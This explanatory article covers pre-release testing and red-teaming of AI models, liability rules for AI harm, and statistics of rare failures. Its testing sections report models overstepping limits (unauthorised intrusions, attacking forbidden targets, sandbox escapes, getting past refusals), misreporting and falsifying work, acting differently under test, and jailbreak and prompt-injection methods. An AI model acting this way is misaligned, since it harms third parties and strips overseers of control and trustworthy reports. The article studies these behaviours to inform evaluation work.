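# Testing AI software before release, and making liability rise with the number of users

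## What testing before release covers, and who answers for harm

Before a company releases a new AI system to the public, its staff, and sometimes outside testers, try to find out what the system does wrong by asking it questions, giving it tasks and scoring the results. Some of this work covers deliberate misuse, such as a request for help with a weapon. Much of the rest covers unintended consequences, which are effects of a system in use that its makers neither specified nor wanted, such as a chatbot inventing a drug dose or agreeing with a user's delusions.

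Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which in practice usually means paying the injured person. Testers see only a small fraction of the use that a popular system gets, so they miss some harms. The proposal to make liability rise with a system's reach, meaning its number of users or interactions, is meant to address those harms.

### From training to release

The developer of an AI model is the organisation that trains it, and the deployer is the organisation that offers it to users in a product or service. For example, a home-insurance company might pay an AI company for access to a model, add its own instructions and documents, name the resulting chatbot, and put it on its website. The AI company is the developer and the insurer is the deployer. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

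The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, divides the making of such a product into six stages, which overlap in practice. The developer first collects an immense number of examples from across the internet and filters out duplicates and some of the harmful material. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run this data through the model for weeks or months. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. In post-training, the developer refines this base model with narrower sets of examples, and with rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones.

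Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. Some tests are pre-release evaluations, which use a fixed set of test inputs and a scoring rule. In others, called red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave so that the developer can find faults before the public does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that evaluators sometimes measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and sometimes look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. They may also examine the company's own safety procedures. The developer can respond by making the model decline certain requests, disclosing the bad behaviour or postponing the release. Patricia Paskov, who directs standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described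 a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the decision to release.

Outside testers are people or organizations, independent of the developer, that examine a model or a company's safety practice. They bring specialist knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a model, but the developer controls how much time they get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to spend five business days examining the Astra model before its release. It got four and cut the scope of its work. Under a voluntary standard that several testing organizations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. According to NPR, no law requires outside evaluation, although the European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a voluntary pledge to work with an independent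 auditor or evaluator.

The model now goes to the insurer, whose engineers connect it to a chat window, a filter that blocks harmful messages and perhaps customer records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this stage system integration, and because of it distinguishes models from systems. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, web access and other software. The distinction matters for testing because the developer's testers never saw the insurer's documents or customers. *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations test AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation, in conditions similar to real use. It also warns buyers of AI technology that a supplier may tolerate risks they would not.

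Once the chatbot is deployed, its users range from AI experts to people using such technology for the first time. NIST also considers people who are affected by a system but never use it, such as a tenant whose landlord acts on the chatbot's advice.

After release, the developer and the insurer collect feedback, track problems and change the product, so a customer who writes to the chatbot a year after launch may be using a version that the original testers never examined. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download loses much of this control, because it cannot recall the copies.

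### Why AI software is hard to test

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions. When an insurer's old claims program miscalculates a payment, an engineer can usually find the faulty line, correct it and rerun the case to confirm the repair. Bugs in large programs of this kind also go unnoticed for years, so AI differs from ordinary software considerably, but only in degree.

A model learns its behaviour from data, so nobody wrote a rule for how the insurer's chatbot should answer a question about a flooded kitchen. The answer depends on a very large number of weights, and an engineer cannot tell what the chatbot will write by inspecting them. NIST's list of ways in which AI risks differ from those of traditional software includes the difficulty of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail, and the possibility that a change during training will fundamentally alter a system's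 performance. Some of these failures are emergent, meaning that they arise from training, from interaction with people or tools, or from wide use, and nobody can find them by inspecting the parts.

The same input can also produce different outputs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software around it usually picks among the likely ones partly by chance. If two customers ask a question in the same words, one may get a right answer and the other a wrong one. A single passed test therefore shows the insurer that the chatbot can answer correctly, but testers have to repeat the question many times to learn how often it does.

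A chat window is also harder to test than an online claims form because it accepts a wider range of inputs. The form has a few dozen fields that each accept a limited set of entries, while the chat window accepts any text, in any language, after any earlier conversation. Customers will raise matters the insurer never planned for. Testers can try only some of these inputs, and NIST lists the difficulty of "determining what to test" among the risks specific to AI.

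The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that results vary more when evaluators test a whole system rather than a model, and more again when several systems act together. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce nonetheless counts evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on safety. Both can be right, because testers learn a good deal about the situations they try but try few of those that arise in use.

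### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Suppose the insurer's chatbot tells a customer a day after a flood that it is safe to switch the electricity back on, and the customer gets a severe shock. Whether anyone has to pay depends on which kind of liability applies.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In US law, according to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, a company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. An AI developer may have to pay damages if it was careless in developing, storing or releasing a system. The injured customer would have to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, perhaps testing the system on questions about flooded homes. Courts judge what is reasonable partly by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably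 have prevented.

Strict liability makes defendants responsible for harm they cause, whether or not they took care. Courts have long applied it to unusually dangerous activities. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Tort Law* describes the case of Pyrodyne, a company held strictly liable over a public fireworks display. The court rejected the company's argument that negligence by the fireworks' manufacturer should relieve it of responsibility.

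Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defects in their products. It combines strict liability with negligence. According to the law professor Catherine Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), US courts moved towards strict liability in the mid-20th century because mass production meant buyers could no longer see how goods were made. Strict liability survives most clearly for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its blueprint, like a bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. For design defects, where the blueprint itself is dangerous, most US courts ask whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks. For missing warnings, they ask whether the maker behaved reasonably.

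This division probably matters a great deal for AI. Every customer of a chatbot gets the same model, so a harmful tendency will usually look like a fault in the design or the warnings. An American claimant suing under product liability would then be arguing about reasonableness again.

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California court ordered the coordination of twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege psychological harm from ChatGPT, which OpenAI's filings describe as a "software based service". The article treats an earlier ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, as a finding that a chatbot was a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open after that ruling. The second reading is safer,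 because the court was deciding only whether the claims could go forward, and the parties settled before it reached the merits. Sharkey argues that judges should ask whether software is mass-produced and exposes many people to harm, rather than whether it is tangible. She would call AI a product because of the scale at which it can cause harm.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and lets an injured person claim without proving fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may rightly expect, and the legislators added that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. The flooded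 customer would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, though courts must ease that burden where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a customer who dropped a valid insurance claim because of what the chatbot said would have to rely on another law.

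Under one exemption, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow the defect to be discovered. The European Union also counts knowledge gained while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still send out updates keeps control. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers would therefore find it harder to avoid liability for a rare fault by showing that the fault was undiscoverable at launch.

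Lawmakers wrote Britain's 1987 strict liability regime for defective products with physical goods in mind. In October 2026 the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, proposed extending it to software and AI systems in its *Product liability* consultation, which closes in January 2027. The commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year.

### One user in a million

Now suppose the dangerous advice about electricity appears only when a customer describes the flood in a certain way, and that it harms one user in a million. In a trial with 1,000 users, the chance that anyone gets hurt is about one in a thousand. With 100 million users, the same unchanged chatbot will harm about 100 people.

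Sharkey observes that new evidence of risk is almost certain to appear once a drug reaches a larger and more varied population than took part in its trials, so US drug makers have a duty to watch for such evidence and revise their warnings. She argues that an AI developer likewise cannot disclaim the risks that emerge in public use just because it red-teamed the model and filed the paperwork.

The idea that liability should rise with the number of users comes from court doctrine, academic proposals and statutes rather than a single founding text. It takes three forms.

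- **More care.** The duty of care rises with use. A company whose chatbot serves 100 million people would have to test and monitor it more thoroughly than a company with 1,000 users, because the same precaution prevents more harm.
- **Larger payments.** The money a company pays rises with use. Under proportional liability, the expected total doubles when use, and so expected harm, doubles. Ordinary damages would work this way if every injured person sued and won, which they do not. Some proposals would make payments grow faster than use.
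- **Duties at a user threshold.** Legislators name a number of users at which additional legal duties begin.

A court normally decides whether a company was careful enough, and what it should pay, only after someone is harmed and sues. Duties triggered by a user threshold apply as soon as a company has enough users, even if its product has never hurt anyone.

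## How red-teaming and pre-release evaluation are carried out

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's tests comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, is a long and detailed example. Astra answers questions and can also work as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task with little supervision. Testing follows a roughly constant order, though companies repeat steps and run several at once. Staff list harms, choose testers, search for failures, score what they find, repair the model, test it again and decide whether to release it.

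### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. Irregular, a security lab, ran one by giving Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. A propensity test measures how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance. OpenAI ran one by starting Astra just after an automatic reviewer had refused it permission to run a command, then counting how often it tried to get around the refusal. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs.

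Testers set up capability tests and propensity tests differently. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at the highest. Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI has 60 questions on the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. Astra answered 63% correctly, below the company's expert mark of 80%, but it had refused many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Propensity tests can overstate how often a model misbehaves if the testers picked hard cases, or understate it if the model recognised the test and behaved well for it.

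Auditors examine the company instead of the model. They might check whether staff ran the tests the company had promised, or who has the authority to overrule those staff. An audit cannot replace tests of the model, because a model can fail badly even if the company was careful, or work well by luck if it was not.

### Listing the harms and choosing the testers

For deliberate misuse, the list is a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help them most. OpenAI tracks three dangerous capabilities: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to improve AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers the same three. For Astra, OpenAI wrote three detailed biological scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker. The hacking scenarios included a self-spreading attack on widely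 used software and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. OpenAI also considered harmful hacking that the model starts on its own, without a malicious user.

Unintended harms are harder to list in advance, so developers rely on failures that have already happened. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on old ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error. It also tests for teenagers' emotional reliance on the chatbot and runs long simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI based one test on an accident earlier in 2026, when agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems, like those that had led to the break-in, and planted easier targets nearby that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden targets in 55% of runs at its highest effort, and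 Astra attacked them in none.

A list made this way leaves out anything nobody has yet seen or imagined. Even known behaviour can lack a test. OpenAI's staff had noticed that agents working for the same user communicated with each other, but none of the company's published measurements covered it.

The developer then decides who will do the testing. Its own staff know the system best and usually have the most time. According to OpenAI, these outside testers examined Astra before its release:

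| Tester | What it examined | Part of what it found |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Astra solved 9 of 10 long attack exercises at least once; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 |
| SecureBio | Biology knowledge and refusals | With safeguards on, Astra refused 83% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95% of harmless ones |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Unauthorised attacks during simulated hacking exercises | Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise |
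| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models | Deception and sabotage | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs; GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 |
| Gray Swan, which builds red-teaming tools | Malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads | An attack got through within 15 attempts about 8.5% of the time, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | Ways round the model's refusals | None that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |

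### Searching for failures

Human red-teamers receive access to the model and a description of what it should refuse, and they return transcripts of the attacks that worked. Many look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI gave the four private organisations "grey-box" access, so unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer of Astra's defences had blocked a request. A jailbreak counted only if it got the model to do something forbidden and the model could still do the work well. Under a looser standard, the organisations would presumably have found some, since OpenAI itself calls jailbreaks endemic to AI models.

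Experts also give a model an open-ended problem and watch what happens. OpenAI's staff asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no hints. After 29 hours it had found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The staff then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official version. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into that version.

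People are too slow to try many thousands of attacks, so developers automate the search. One language model, the attacker, receives a forbidden goal and writes a prompt. The model under test replies, a grader scores the reply, and the attacker adjusts its approach and tries again. Developers keep the attacks that succeed, rerun them against later models and use some of them in training.

One measured part of this automated search on Astra took about 200,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 23 years on a single chip. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000. GPU-hours are a poor guide to thoroughness here, because the Astra figure covers only part of the work and OpenAI's newer attackers need less computing power. The search also had access to the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which a real attacker would not have. It found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help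 write hacking tools, and OpenAI added defences against them.

An automated attacker may mostly produce variations on attacks it has already learned, and a model trained against it may learn to resist only that attacker. To check for this, OpenAI used an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training to write half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Astra refused 97% of the prompts about high-risk biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 6%. Some of that gap comes from the test itself, because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models.

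These searches would probably miss the insurer's chatbot telling a flooded customer that it is safe to switch the electricity back on, because the customer isn't attacking the chatbot.

Testing a capable agent can also do damage. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. The Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, which draws on AFP, adds that agents built on OpenAI's models entered US federal agency websites and an Australian government health statistics portal without authorisation.

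### Scoring the outputs

Scoring turns transcripts into a rate, such as the share of runs in which the model lied. An answer key is enough for multiple-choice questions. For longer outputs, another program or language model usually applies the scoring rule, and it can make mistakes. OpenAI found that the public grader for one hacking benchmark could not reliably tell whether an attack had used the intended flaw, so it added a second model to check.

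Models can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. In a test on proteins, some unfinished versions of a model worked out from a variable's name that exactly one of five options was correct. OpenAI has retired that test. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark made from published software flaws, but on one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built another version of the benchmark from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

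Attack success rates depend heavily on what testers count. In OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, such as text on a web page that tells an agent to send out a user's files, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. Gray Swan used different attacks and reported an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Both figures can be accurate, but Gray Swan's is closer to the success rate a persistent attacker would have.

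Evaluators also need a baseline to interpret a model's score. For a test of 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories, OpenAI used the results of 36 experts. An expert at the 80th percentile scored about 31%, and Astra scored 56%. For its newer tests of biological design, OpenAI set provisional thresholds based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting them was difficult.

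### Repairing the model and testing it again

After finding failures, developers can retrain the model on them, add a filter, or change its instructions. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, where the instructions were ambiguous and mistakes were easy to make. GPT-5.6 Sol did something harmful, such as making an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of runs. When OpenAI gave it a policy on when to stop and ask the user, the rate fell to 8.0%. Astra, whose training had made it more cautious, had a rate of 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it.

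A repair usually makes the model refuse some harmless requests. Astra handled 97.8% of harmless biology requests without over-refusing, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than those on Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new filters just as robust.

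Developers first retest a new model on old failures. OpenAI reran known jailbreaks against Astra and found no material loss of resistance, but resistance can change between versions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that jailbreak resistance had declined in the two models it released in November. OpenAI then adjusted what those models refuse. Developers also need new tests, since a model may pass an old one only because it trained on something similar. OpenAI wrote several of its tests of Astra's conduct after training had finished.

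### The decision to release, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. A high capability score brings more safeguards but does not necessarily stop a release. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI eventually concluded that Astra had crossed the critical threshold, and released it with tighter limits on hacking help and a system that monitors agents for unauthorised actions.

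Anthropic deals with the same problem by releasing one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for all users, with strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

OpenAI scrapped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 because of how the model behaved in internal tests, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September. The model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, and used external tools when that was unsafe. It also failed to tell users accurately what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. The model had improved on "laziness", the habit of giving up when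 a task gets hard, but OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action.

OpenAI set that bar and judged its own model against it. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI reported that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This is similar to one of the faults that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, so a model can apparently have some degree of that fault and still meet the bar.

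### Publishing the report

The system card is a public summary, and the developer chooses most of what goes into it. OpenAI reasonably leaves out details of its safeguards that could help attackers, but outsiders then have to trust, in part, that those safeguards are adequate. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now". There is no common standard for what a report must include, and developers often give little detail about how they reached a result. Some outside testers publish their own reports in full.

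Cards also contain errors. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September. One revision corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. Another added a warning that a test with no observed failures does not mean the model is reliable elsewhere.

### What outside testers can see

The developer decides what outside testers can see and how long they have. For an earlier collaboration, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It also switched off certain defences so that the institute could probe the others separately. Few testers get that much access. Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of Astra, and for two of them it had high-volume access and could read the model's reasoning. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it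 had to use an older model for some comparisons.

The UK AI Security Institute also ran short of time when testing Astra. It found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model does so. It also could not complete its tests of how well monitors work when the model acts as an agent. In long simulated hacking runs, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing.

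Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power. A tester who refuses their terms gets no access, so he wants the law to require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be.

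Some evaluators have financial or personal ties to the companies whose models they test. METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because they give it free computing and access to unreleased models. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on the project covered by the disclosure had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR otherwise takes no payment from the companies and says it controls its own methods. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to other companies.

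These ties do not show that any particular result is wrong, and they are hard to avoid because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power and on AI evaluation for the British government, pointed out that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. Academics and government bodies could do more of the work.

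In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntarily pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business. The Accord brings no government regulation for now, according to NPR. Evaluators still have no shared rules for working with the companies they assess, so each company can largely negotiate its own terms with its auditor.

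In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Miranda Bogen and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warn that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. They give the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

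### How far the results carry

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra as substantial evidence either way about the model's conduct, because it had little time for testing and the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test.

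OpenAI cautions that Astra's clean record with the forbidden hacking targets does not establish that it would respect every boundary in real use. It says its decision need not rest on any single test. It considers the results alongside simulations based on its employees' real coding tasks, and it monitors the model after release. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model's actions contained. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But the newer model also voiced more suspicion that it was in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The company therefore also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and research into the model's internal workings.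 It rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

Several imperfect kinds of evidence are better than one, provided they do not all fail for the same reason. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could make several kinds of evidence misleading at once. However, Mallen thinks evaluators have learned something important, which is that current models do not seem to be gaming their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal.

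Small details of a test's setup can greatly change its results. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, that fell to 2 in 500. The insurer's engineers write their own instructions and could easily leave out the sentence about the internet.

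## Why rare failures appear only after wide release

Even if the insurer's engineers write careful instructions, and the testers choose sensible questions and score every answer correctly, the testers can still miss a serious fault because they will not ask enough questions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in public use answer billions a day.

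### The chance of at least one failure

Let p be the chance that one use of the chatbot goes wrong, and suppose that the uses are independent, so one customer's result has no effect on another's. Each use goes well with probability 1 − p. Two uses both go well with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

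1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n users has a probability p of experiencing a failure, the expected number of failures is n × p. The dangerous advice about electricity harmed one user in a million, so we can take p to be 0.000001.

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

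Suppose a chatbot fails once in every million uses. Testers who try it 10,000 times have a 99% chance of seeing no failures. If the public then uses it a billion times, it will fail about 1,000 times.

Failures can come in bursts because real uses are not fully independent. After a storm, thousands of customers may ask nearly the same question in one week, and a chatbot that answers it badly will fail many times. The long-run average number of failures is still n × p, where n is the number of uses and p is the chance of failure per use. Testing a chatbot on 10,000 near-identical questions also reveals much less than testing it on 10,000 different ones.

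### What a clean run of tests supports

Testers usually have the reverse problem. They have run n tests without a failure, and they want to know how high p could still be. A clean run has probability (1 − p)^n, which is tiny if p is large. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

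Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without failing, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this zero-failure bound the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983. To support a rate below one in a million, testers need about 3 million clean tests, or about 4.7 million tests in all if one fails. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the requirement for a rate of one in a billion at about three billion clean runs.

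Suppose a company expects people to use a popular chatbot N times over its lifetime and wants evidence that no more than about one use will go wrong. Under this bound, supporting a failure rate below 1/N takes 3N tests without a failure, which is three times the expected number of uses.

A large developer could probably afford to put three million short questions to a chatbot. Scoring the answers is harder, because a grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would raise 3,000 false alarms for people to check. Long tasks can't be tested at this scale, since Astra needed more than 40 hours for a single attack on a browser.

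Clean results are still useful evidence against common failures. Kaur calculates that if the true failure rate is one in 100, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, is large enough for that but far too small for rare failures, because 520 clean answers support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. At that rate, a million similar requests could still draw nearly 6,000 harmful answers.

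Kaur also compares a clean run of 520 prompts with a single observed failure as evidence on whether a developer has halved the harm rate. At a harm rate of one in 100, the clean run counts for 1.4 times as much as the failure. At one in 10,000, the failure counts for about 26 times as much as the clean run.

Skilled red-teamers can learn more per attempt than they would from a fixed set of prompts. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If that attack fails once, the tester has learned about as much as from 4,400 benchmark prompts that produce no harm, in a test for a harm with a rate of one in 1,000. But an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models does not help distinguish them, however high its success rate.

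Readers of a system card need to know how many tests produced a reported failure rate of 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares near-zero results from several developers and finds that they count different things. A figure from OpenAI covered repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. Without the number of tests and the rounding rule, readers can't tell whether 0% means no failures or a few failures rounded down.

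### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into this limit long before today's chatbots. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, derived the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered systems such as flight controls, which may have to keep the chance of failure in a ten-hour mission to one in a billion. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Engineers testing one copy until it failed would expect to wait more than a million years, and with 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years.

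Whether testing can find rare failures depends on how many inputs the system will receive in service compared with how many the testers can try. Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers would need 16 days to test a system that receives one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. AI developers can run copies of a model far more cheaply than NASA could run flight computers, but a popular chatbot also receives far more inputs across all its users.

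The aircraft requirement sounds extreme until one counts the aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a rate of one failure per billion hours still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also ask what a clean record is worth to somebody with no other reason to trust the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t clean hours is

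t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. The same calculation works if we count uses instead of hours. If the chatbot gets through 10,000 tests without a failure, it has an even chance of getting through the next 10,000 uses without one, and about a one in 100,000 chance of getting through the next billion.

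Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves, because testers find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose testers increased their total testing time almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli took a program whose faults other researchers had removed one at a time, and extended the trend to the reliability standard for flight controls. To meet that standard, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

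A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that it hasn't except to run the software for a long time without a failure. This is a serious difficulty for AI developers, who alternate between testing a model and retraining it, because tests passed before the last round of training are evidence about a slightly different model.

Other evidence can supplement testing, such as a simple design, a good record with similar products, or a mathematical proof that part of a program is correct. If engineers can prove that a program works on all but a small set of inputs, they need to test only that set. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining such evidence would raise confidence, though not dramatically. They also warned that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. It is hard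 to see how anyone could formally describe a good answer from a chatbot that gives advice about wet electrics.

Self-driving cars raise the same problem. In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that humans drive. Kalra and Paddock, in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016), used the zero-failure bound to calculate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

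Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. They calculated that common events need less testing. A few million failure-free miles could show an acceptable rate of reported injuries, though they expected real cars to have some failures in that distance. Similarly, the insurer's testers can measure how often the chatbot misstates an excess but will struggle to measure how often it endangers somebody's life.

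### Forecasting failures that testing did not produce

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to learn more from a small test. Even when a model passes every question, some questions come closer to producing a bad answer than others. A tester can measure this by putting the same question to the model many times. The chance that a given input, sampled once, produces a specified bad output is called its elicitation probability. If 3 answers in 10,000 are dangerous, that probability is 0.0003, and a tester who asked the question only once would almost certainly have recorded a pass.

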